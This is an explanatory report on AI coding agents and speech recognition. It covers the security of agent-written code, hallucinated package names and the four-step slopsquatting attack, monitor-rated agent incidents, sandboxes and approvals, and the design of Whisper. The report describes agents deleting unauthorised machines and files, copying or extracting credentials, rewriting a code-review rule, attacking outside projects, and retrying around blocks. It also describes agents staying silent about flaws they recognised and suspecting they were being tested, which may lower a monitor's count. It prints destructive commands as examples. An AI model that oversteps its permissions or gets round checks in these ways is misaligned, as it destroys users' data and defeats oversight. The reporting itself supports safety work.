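A newer benchmark with a similar approach covers more languages and models. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code that had contained them and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description. Each vulnerability yielded three tasks, in which the agents rewrote a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked and attacked the running program. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for code that both worked and resisted the attacks, at 25.1%. Anthropic's safety filter rejected some of its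 attempts, so this score may slightly understate its ability.

An agent can test its code thoroughly and still leave it insecure. In one task, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to rebuild a service that imports data from an uploaded archive. It wrote 207 lines of code and its own test, which grew to 33 checks, and it found and fixed a problem with damaged archives. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi had used a file reader's default setting, which lets an uploaded file create objects of the attacker's choosing inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the reader's safe setting.

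Tenzai, a security startup, had five commercial agents build the same three complete applications from the same prompts and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. None was an exploitable case of SQL injection or cross-site scripting. But all five agents wrote code vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should not contact. Four of the five also built applications that let customers order a negative number of items. Tenzai was most concerned that the agents hadn't tried to add some standard protections.

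### Flaws that spread from the surrounding code

The original Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, and current agents have a similar problem. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five models for it, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They built 20 tasks from five open-source C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a piece of security-critical code and made two copies of the project. The copies differed in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check, such as making sure that data fits in the memory set aside for it. The agents then had to write the missing code from the same description in both copies.

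All five agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure copy, by 25 to 49 percentage points. In a second experiment, the agents built a web application alongside finished ones they didn't need to consult. The gap between working alongside secure applications and working alongside insecure ones averaged only 7.8 points. Good examples made the agents' code more secure and bad ones made it less secure, which suggests that the agents follow whatever pattern they find.

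The agents often recognised the flaw when asked. For each vulnerable solution, Sun and colleagues asked the agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. Before being asked, Opus had warned about the flaw in 11.8% of cases when handing over the code, and Astra in none.

This is close to what Chen and colleagues meant in 2021 by a misaligned code model, which gives the user worse output than it could have. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent may not have looked for bugs until it was asked about them. When asked to explain their code, the agents answered in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own choices is weak evidence by itself, but the comparison between the two copies supports this one.

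Telling agents to follow the project's style, as programmers reasonably might, widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, still left a gap of 11 to 32 points. Sun and colleagues worry that each new flaw will lead agents to write more like it, though they tested only one round of changes.

### Why the figures disagree

Even a single model's results differ greatly between benchmarks. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in tests by Wu and colleagues (first two rows) and Sun and colleagues (other four rows).

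| Task | Condition | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild removed code from a description | No mention of security | 24.7% |
| Rebuild removed code from a description | One-sentence security reminder | 46.2% |
| Fill a gap in a C or C++ project | Similar code is insecure | 42% |
| Fill a gap in a C or C++ project | Similar code is insecure, with a reminder | 68% |
| Fill a gap in a C or C++ project | Similar code is secure | 91% |
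| Fill a gap in a C or C++ project | Similar code is secure, with a reminder | 100% |

Much of the difference comes from how the studies defined success. Sun and colleagues required only that the project build and that one known attack fail. Wu and colleagues required the code to pass every functional test and resist every attack, and they favoured vulnerabilities with complicated fixes in large projects. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of programming work, so none of these percentages can be taken as the share of AI-written code that is secure.

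Results also depend on how flaws are detected. A static scanner reads code without running it and checks it for known patterns of bad code. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that scanners both miss real flaws and flag harmless code. An exploit, which is a working attack on the running program, proves that a flaw is real. But exploits find only the flaws that their authors thought to test for, so results based on them tend to overstate security.

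Veracode's scanner found cross-site scripting in most of the relevant tasks, while Tenzai found no exploitable case in 15 applications. Web frameworks may partly explain the difference. Many of them automatically make text harmless before displaying it, so a function that looks dangerous in isolation may be safe in a finished application. However, 15 applications are too few to confirm this.

Security tests can also be as easy to fool as functional ones. Wu and colleagues started with an existing collection of vulnerabilities and found that many of its tests searched the source code for particular words. A program with the right comment could pass some of these tests even if the flaw remained, so the researchers had experts rewrite them.

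Several of these figures come from companies that sell security products. Veracode's July announcement ends by recommending its own products, and Tenzai used its own product to find the flaws it reported. *Your Vibecoded App Is Probably Hackable* (Stanley, 2026) quotes Tenzai's researchers as writing that "coding agents cannot be trusted to design secure applications". That conclusion suits a company that sells security testing, but the academic results are no more flattering to the models. The top score in another vendor's ranking, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, was 24% in April 2026, close to the best scores on the two benchmarks built from real vulnerabilities. Commercial interest affects the choice of headline more than the direction of the results. Wu and colleagues also have an interest, since some of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They used a Qwen model to help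 write the tests and also ranked it, though it finished in the middle.

### Do better models write safer code?

Veracode's results suggest that newer, larger and more specialised models mostly don't write more secure code. The average score has barely changed since Veracode's first report, and the best score fell from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025 (Veracode, 2025) to 68% for GPT-5.5 in July 2026. Large models averaged 53% and small ones 51%. Models specialised for code did no better than general ones. Reasoning models did slightly better, with 56% against 51% for the rest.

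Wu and colleagues found similar results. Five of their six agents completed about 90% of the tasks, but scored only 16% to 25% when solutions also had to be secure. Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code. Larger tasks were harder to complete, but the share of solutions that both worked and were secure did not fall. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap in the code tends to reproduce the original flawed design, while one starting from scratch can choose its own.

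However, models now avoid some classic mistakes fairly reliably, as the SQL injection results show. Stronger models also seem able to write more secure code than they do by default. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max rose by 16 to 22 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had completed the fewest tasks, gained only one point.

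Whether general skill helps depends largely on the flaw. Across the six agents, 34% of solutions to memory-safety tasks were working and secure, against 2% for server-side request forgery and under 1% for tasks where the program might reveal private information. A memory error can usually be prevented with a check in the code being written, which a careful programmer includes without being asked. But programmers can't reliably prevent leaks without knowing who should see which data, and the task descriptions left this out. The reminder barely helped with leaks. The missing information partly explains these failures, but real users leave out the same things.

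Reviewing the code afterwards only partly solves the problem. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on 353 tasks that required finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The best agent, GLM-5.3, fully succeeded in 28% of runs, though agents often made partial progress. These tasks are much harder than spotting a flaw in code the agent has just written. A second model might catch some of what the first misses, because different models fail on different tasks. For 44% of the tasks in Wu and colleagues' study, at least one of the six agents produced a secure solution, but none did for the rest.

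### Do programmers notice?

Two user studies from 2022 compared programmers with and without an AI assistant and reached different conclusions. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people a set of security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message and querying a database. Those with an assistant based on Codex wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their requests wrote safer code.

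Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found that an AI assistant had little effect on the security of students' code. They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. To encrypt a message safely, a programmer has to know which of several working methods is secure, and may rely on an assistant's confident suggestion instead. Writing a shopping list in C mostly requires managing memory carefully, and students make many mistakes with that even without an assistant. Both studies were small and tested assistants that suggested code for a person to accept or reject, so they provide little evidence about agents that write whole programs.

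Coding agents leave people fewer chances to notice a flaw. Wu and colleagues describe users who check that the program works but rarely read the code. If the program runs and the agent doesn't mention a flaw, the user has no particular reason to suspect one. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, of whom 68% used coding agents daily at work.

### Packages that do not exist

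Programs rely on packages, pieces of software that other people have published. Python programmers get most of theirs from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

A code model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, a mistake called package hallucination. At first it does little harm, because the command to install the package fails with an error. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, describes how an attacker can exploit it:

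1. The attacker asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions and collects the invented package names.
2. The attacker registers a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A programmer asks a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
4. The programmer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

When a model writes code that imports a nonexistent package, an attacker can create a package with that name, whereas nobody can make a false date in a chat reply true. Registering the package also removes the error message that would have alerted the programmer. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the name "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

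Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names they gave against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer much worse than the others. The best model did no better than the best in the earlier study. The questions may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the measured rates too low. None of the models was run as an agent that could look packages up.

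These rates are easy to overestimate. A Python package often has one name for installing it and another for using it in a program. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct uses of the second name as invented packages. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 names, probably in part because they learned from the same tutorials. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models at once. A search for such names on the scale of the study costs only about $1,160.

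So far, few people seem to have registered these names. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident and stayed online for about six months. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each case. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication. At least one of the newly registered packages contained malware, while others may have come from researchers or people protecting the name. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

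Smaller models that people run on their own computers may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), an automatic classifier flagged 21.7% of the packages that such models recommended. Half of the flagged packages, about 11% of all recommendations, didn't exist. The other half were already on PyPI, but the classifier flagged their descriptions as suspicious. The paper treats these as squatted names or poor imitations, but they include a package from Mozilla, so the classifier probably flagged some harmless ones. Even so, the obvious defence of checking that a package exists doesn't work once an attacker has registered the name.

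### Counting published vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced into real software, whereas benchmarks measure what models write in a test. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it found 78, of which 43 were of high or critical severity.

The method starts from public security advisories. For each one, software looks for the change that fixed the vulnerability and uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced it. It then searches that earlier change for traces of any of 40 AI coding tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, a language model checks whether the AI-written change actually caused the vulnerability.

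The method misses cases at each step. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories had a fix to examine, and closed-source software can't be covered. Many tools leave no trace, and programmers can delete the traces left by other tools. According to Vibe Security Radar itself, the tracing can also identify the wrong change, and the language model can misjudge borderline cases. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the count, but this isn't evidence that they write worse code than their rivals. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* attributes their share partly to the clear signatures they leave.

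Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. This is a rough guess based on projects such as OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that appears to be largely AI-written. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

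The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Growing use of coding agents could explain much of this rise, even if the quality of their code stayed the same. People are also finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by July the year's total was running more than 46% above forecast, partly because AI helps to find vulnerabilities. About a quarter of the AI-linked cases came from OpenClaw, so attention to a single program can noticeably change the count. The count also comes without figures for how much code the tools wrote or how many flaws people would have introduced in writing the same programs.

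## What goes wrong when a coding agent acts on its own?

A coding agent can do damage while it works, because it runs commands on a real computer, some of which can't be undone. A security flaw, by contrast, usually does no harm until someone attacks the finished program.

### From a vague request to an empty folder

A coding agent plans a change, makes it, runs the tests and repeats until they pass, as The AI Engineer's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes. The agent sees the result of a command only after the command has run. If a test fails, it can try again, but if it deletes something by mistake, the output comes too late to prevent it.

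Take the request to "clean the folder", which OpenAI warns about in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose the folder holds a program's source code, leftovers from earlier builds, a new spreadsheet of test results and a file of passwords. The programmer keeps earlier versions of the code with a tool called Git, but hasn't yet added the spreadsheet and has told Git to ignore the password file so that it never ends up in a shared copy. Asked to clean the folder, the agent might run one of the commands that OpenAI lists:

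```
git clean -xfd
```

This command deletes everything Git isn't tracking. The `d` extends the deletion to whole folders, and the `x` extends it to files Git ignores. The build leftovers disappear, as the programmer wanted, but so do the spreadsheet and the passwords. Git can't restore them because it never stored them, and the command bypasses the recycle bin. Adding an `n` would have made Git list the files without deleting any.

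In this example the command worked as intended, but the agent chose the wrong one. An agent can also have a sensible plan and make a mistake in carrying it out. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* reports on a Reddit user whose agent was supposed to remove temporary Python folders. A misplaced backslash in its script erased the whole drive. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another user describes asking the agent to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. It deleted files across the main drive instead, and the user noticed only when it began to report files it had no permission to delete. By then it had deleted about 700 GB.

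### When the user edits the same files

OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. A plausible reason is that the model treats the unexpected edits as errors, and the quickest way to undo them is a command that restores an earlier version of the code and discards every change made since.

To correct this, OpenAI had another model play the user during GPT-5.3-Codex's reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't undo them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex software telling the model to sort out such conflicts with the user before continuing.

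The table shows scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), with 1 being a perfect score. The first row comes from the test OpenAI developed to check whether this training had worked. The other two come from a harder test, where the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session without altering the simulated user's work.

| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
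|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Undid its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Preserved the user's work | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The simulated user seems to have helped with the problem it was designed for. But GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on the harder test, so learning to leave a conflicting edit alone evidently didn't teach it to track which changes were its own. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 specifically to do this, but it still scored only 0.53 for preserving the user's work.

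For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra prompts that urged caution and tried to train the model to be cautious instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three versions, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, and Luna, the smallest, scored 0.73. An agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing very little, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both finished the task correctly and left the user's data alone. Sol and GPT-5.5 tied at 0.44 on that measure. The test plants user changes where the agent's work is likely to conflict with them, so these scores are a poor guide to how often users lose work in ordinary sessions.

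### Doing more than the user asked

The GPT-5.6 system card, which OpenAI first issued with a preview of the model in June 2026, describes a different sort of failure. An OpenAI employee had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

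In another case, a user had asked Sol to keep a job running on a remote machine, but the job couldn't read its files. Sol searched the user's computer for stored login credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The commands worked, but the user had never given permission for them.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness combined with a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. To measure the behaviour, OpenAI took records of its own staff's coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same points, and used a model to simulate the computer's responses. An automatic monitor then rated each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or switching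 off a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not observed Sol taking any.

Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. OpenAI called the absolute rates low. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort partly explains the increase, and found that prompts telling the model to keep going could make the problem worse. Persistence is also much of what makes an agent useful, since one that gave up at every obstacle would need constant attention. OpenAI advised supervising the agent, particularly in long sessions.

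### The July 2026 deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Within days, developers reported that it had deleted their files. One lost nearly everything on his Mac, according to Techzine. The OECD's incident record, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), also mentions the deletion of whole databases, though its summary was generated by AI from press coverage.

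Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Most commonly, he said, the user had enabled Full Access, a mode in which commands run without a sandbox, and had not enabled automatic review of risky actions. The model then tried to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary folder and deleted the user's actual home folder by mistake.

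`$HOME` is a setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, with its documents, photos and projects. The following two commands show one way for the mistake to happen, though not necessarily what happened in July:

```
export HOME=/tmp/build-files
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first command points a setting at a temporary folder, and the second deletes whatever folder that setting points to, without asking for confirmation. In the same session, the two commands delete only the temporary folder. But if the agent's software starts a new session for each command, the setting returns to its normal value and the second command deletes the user's personal folder.

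Sottiaux called this an honest mistake. OpenAI also said it happened extremely rarely but shouldn't happen at all, even in Full Access mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The explanation is convincing for the lost personal folders, but it doesn't obviously account for the databases, unless they were stored in one of those folders.

In August, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse settings like `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on deletion commands and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that the company removed a way to turn on Full Access by accident, which suggests that some users may have had it on unintentionally. Checking a deletion command's targets before it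 runs should catch mistakes like the one with `$HOME`, but it would probably not have protected the three virtual machines, because Sol had specifically selected those machines for deletion.

Anthropic's models have made similar mistakes. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, a developer asked Claude for a backup on a Windows computer. Claude's command program wrote the location of the user's folder in the style of another operating system, and Claude apparently mistook it for the location of a misplaced backup. It deleted the folder and replied, "Sorry, typo." Another developer lost a 700 GB home folder while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Anthropic's safety system had earlier moved that session to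 an older model, which may have contributed to the deletion.

### How much better is GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI repeated its simulation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 times (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Less serious flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. The drop from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are other reasons for caution.

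Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, which could explain some of its lower rate of serious flags. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check can't detect suspicions a model doesn't write down. The monitor also judged behaviour largely by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, which is harder to correct for. Some of the improvement could therefore be a fall in what the monitor can see, although a deletion or a changed password would still show up in the commands.

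Separate tests in simulated workplaces, with email, sales and project-management software, support the same conclusion and depend less on the model's reasoning. The tests used ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to provoke mistakes. Without a written policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. With the policy, which users get by default, neither did. Giving Sol, the older model, the policy therefore prevented destructive actions in this test as well as replacing it with Astra did. Even with the policy, Sol produced some unintended outcome, such as a leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 8.0% of cases, compared with 3.0% for Astra.

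Astra still sometimes exceeds its instructions. In one flagged case, the user asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. In another, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live, and Astra rewrote the rule to allow an exception. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

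The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar when it gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. That fits OpenAI's diagnosis that its models treat anything not prohibited as allowed. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. It also often considered whether the environment was simulated, so the institute is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

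OpenAI's rates come from its own monitor and its own employees' work, so they aren't directly comparable with anything Anthropic or Google might measure. Anthropic evidently shares the concern, though. Its main alignment worry about Claude Mythos Preview was that the model might take dangerous or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the model's system card. There is also a report about GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of OpenAI's Astra. By one user's account, a botched restart cost more than $10,000, as described in lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a complaint on the Codex project's GitHub page.

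### What sandboxes and approvals prevent

An approval policy sets when an agent must ask before going outside its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation describes the two as separate controls that work together. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the agent and any program it starts, so its limits apply even if the model misunderstands the user. With the usual settings, the `$HOME` mistake would have produced an error message, because the personal folder is outside the project.

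Codex turns off network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This guards against leaks and prompt injection, in which the model obeys outside text as if the user had written it. It also keeps the agent away from remote machines like the three that Sol cleaned up. But many tasks need a connection, if only to download a missing package. Once the user has allowed one and the agent holds the right credentials, a limit on local files doesn't protect data stored elsewhere.

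Sandboxes also vary in what they cover. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) but not Claude's own file-editing tools or its connectors to other services, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Another option is to put the boundary outside the agent's software. In November, Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) introduced prototypes that send every command from Claude Code, Codex or a third agent, Pi, to a separate Linux system, which can access only the folders and internet addresses the user has chosen. Codex's cloud version also runs separately, on OpenAI's computers, so even a disastrous deletion there doesn't affect the user's own disk.

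The agent needs to be able to change files in the project folder, so a sandbox does little to protect them from a command like `git clean`. An approval prompt can stop the command if the user reads the prompt and knows what `git clean -xfd` deletes. A backup helps whatever caused the loss, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too.

People switch these protections off mainly because they get in the way. When Wiesen joined OpenAI in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows, according to his *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or turn on Full Access. Codex now has a Windows sandbox, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits on Windows, macOS and Linux. But a sandbox's limits can also lead people to turn on Full Access. One user in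 the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had done so because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. About 240 GB then disappeared from the user's second drive.

Approval prompts are a particular nuisance in long sessions, because the agent may wait hours for someone to click a button. OpenAI addresses this with Auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether to allow an action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

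Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. If only about seven were worth refusing, most people would soon start clicking "yes" without reading, so replacing the person may lose less protection than it seems to. But the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review catches "many of the actions humans would want stopped", so it may miss some.

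Blocking an action also works only if the agent accepts the decision. In a test that began just after Auto-review had blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. When the models encountered an ordinary warning or an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but an agent that treats access restrictions as bugs to fix is hard to contain with warnings alone.

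### Low rates and heavy use

Even a rate of 0.063% produces many serious flags over enough tasks. OpenAI's monitoring covers tens of millions of coding-agent sessions inside the company alone, according to AINews. Ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 serious flags at Astra's rate, compared with about 13,500 at Sol's. If people gave Astra twice as many tasks because it is safer, the total would be roughly the same as with Sol.

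The same arithmetic applies to one person. A programmer who gives an agent ten tasks a day for 230 working days gives it 2,300 a year, and at Astra's rate could expect one or two serious flags:

2,300 × 0.00063 ≈ 1.4

This assumes that the programmer's work resembles that of OpenAI's staff, which may not be true. The simulation also covered only the agent's last turn in each task, and a long session with many turns has more chances to go wrong. But a flagged action doesn't always cause damage. The agent that read Slack messages with a borrowed key overstepped its instructions, though it may not have harmed anything, and only some of the flags involve deletion.

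A count of flags also gives overwriting a paragraph-sized edit the same weight as losing a drive if the monitor rates both at level 3. For deletions, the worst case matters more than the average, and it depends heavily on what the agent could access and whether a copy existed.

People also delete the wrong folder, and none of these figures include a comparison with programmers doing the same work by hand. A fair comparison would have to account for the number of commands, since an agent can run hundreds while its user is at lunch, and for supervision. The notes on Claude Mythos Preview list three reasons why Anthropic's best-aligned model so far could also pose its greatest alignment risk: it can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for people to follow, and people have less incentive to watch a model that is usually right.

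## How does a speech recogniser turn sound into text?

A speech recogniser can do harm only through the text it writes, because it doesn't run commands or delete files. Its typical mistakes depend on how it turns sound into words. Whisper is a good example to examine in detail because OpenAI published its design and weights, and many other recognisers build on it. Srivastav and colleagues trace 32% of the open models in their ranking to Whisper's design or trained parts.

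### From sound waves to a grid of numbers

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. Whisper's software converts each recording to 16,000 measurements a second, or 480,000 for a 30-second piece. It then computes a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong the sound is at each pitch and moment. Radford and colleagues used a 25-millisecond window that moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps. At each step, the software measures the sound in 80 bands of pitch, which are narrower at the low end, where human hearing is more precise. Thirty seconds of sound become a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows. A long vowel shows up as a few horizontal stripes, and an "s" as a smudge near the top.

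The half of Whisper that processes sound is called the encoder. It first merges neighbouring columns, which leaves 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. A stack of transformer layers (32 in the largest version) then processes all the positions together. Each position ends up as a list of numbers that reflects the sounds around it as well as its own. This context helps because people slur many sounds, which can then be recognised only as part of a word. The encoder outputs these lists of numbers and doesn't choose any words.

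### A language model conditioned on sound

The other half, the decoder, is the language model that writes the transcript. For each token, a calculation called attention weights each of the 1,500 positions and blends them accordingly. The decoder combines this blend with the text so far to predict the next token.

Suppose a doctor says "take one tablet twice a day" and a cough covers the last word. The preceding text makes "day" very likely, so Whisper will probably write it, and it will usually be right. But Whisper might write "day" even if the doctor had said "week". The transcript would not show that the word came from the rest of the sentence rather than from the recording.

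Whisper uses the same decoder for several tasks, and special tokens specify which one. For ordinary English speech, the sequence is:

1. A token marks the start of the transcript.
2. A language token identifies English, one of 99 languages in the original version. If nobody is speaking, Whisper should produce the no-speech token here instead.
3. A task token selects transcription or translation into English.
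4. A timestamp token gives the start of the first caption, to the nearest 20 milliseconds. Another token can switch timestamps off.
5. The words follow, and then a timestamp for the end of the caption.
6. After the last caption, a token marks the end of the transcript.

OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a reference page for programmers, shows Whisper's output for a short recording: "The beach was a popular spot on a hot summer day." Apart from the markers for start, language, task and end, the output has 14 tokens, with one for each of the eleven words, one for the full stop and two for timestamps. The timestamps are 166 steps of 20 milliseconds apart, or 3.32 seconds, the length of the recording.

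In a longer recording, the software uses the last timestamp to decide where the next 30-second piece starts. It can also give the decoder the text of the previous piece, which may help with unclear words but can carry a mistake forward. A faster method cuts the recording into overlapping pieces and transcribes each one separately. This lowers accuracy by up to half a percentage point, according to OpenAI's *Whisper*, the published description of a later version called large-v3.

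### Learning from captions on the web

Radford and colleagues trained the 2022 version on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online. A typical academic collection with checked transcripts had about 1,000 hours. About 117,000 of the 680,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 were speech in other languages paired with English translations.

Researchers call this weak supervision, because nobody had verified that the transcripts matched the audio. Radford and colleagues tried to filter out the worst transcripts. They discarded those written entirely in capitals or lower case, which probably came from older speech recognisers. They also trained an initial model, looked at the sources where it made the most errors, and found captions that covered only part of the speech or were out of step with it. Some bad data still got through. Most of the 9,000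 hours labelled as Welsh speech with English translations was actually English speech that an automatic language detector had misidentified.

The quantity and variety of the training data made up for much of this. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, Whisper and an older recogniser trained on those audiobooks both got 2.7% of words wrong. On other kinds of recording, Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average. More data eventually brought smaller gains, at least in English. A medium-sized version had an error rate of 30.5% after training on 3,405 hours, 10.9% after 54,486 hours and 9.9% after the full collection.

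Early versions of Whisper also added speakers' names that nobody had said, and these plausible guesses were almost always wrong. Many web transcripts label each speaker, as in "Dr Patel: Good morning", so training rewarded the model for predicting a name even though 30 seconds of sound rarely reveals one. Radford and colleagues stopped this by briefly fine-tuning Whisper on transcripts without such labels. This fixed the problem with names, but captions also contain other text that nobody speaks.

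OpenAI trained large-v3 on one million hours of weakly labelled audio and four million hours transcribed by an earlier version, large-v2. Four-fifths of the training transcripts came from a speech recogniser, although in 2022 the team had worked to exclude machine-made transcripts. Large-v2 produces much better transcripts than the recognisers they had in mind then, and OpenAI reports that large-v3 makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2. But a model trained this way can also learn its predecessor's mistakes, including any sentences that large-v2 invented.

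### Catching bad output

Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over or writes text unrelated to the audio. The software around the model therefore calculates three numbers for each piece of the transcript. The table shows their values for the sentence about the beach.

| Measure | Beach sentence | Warning level | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −0.29 | Below −1 | Text that the model rated as unlikely, often because the sound was unclear |
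| Compression ratio | 1.24 | Above 2.4 | Repeated phrases |
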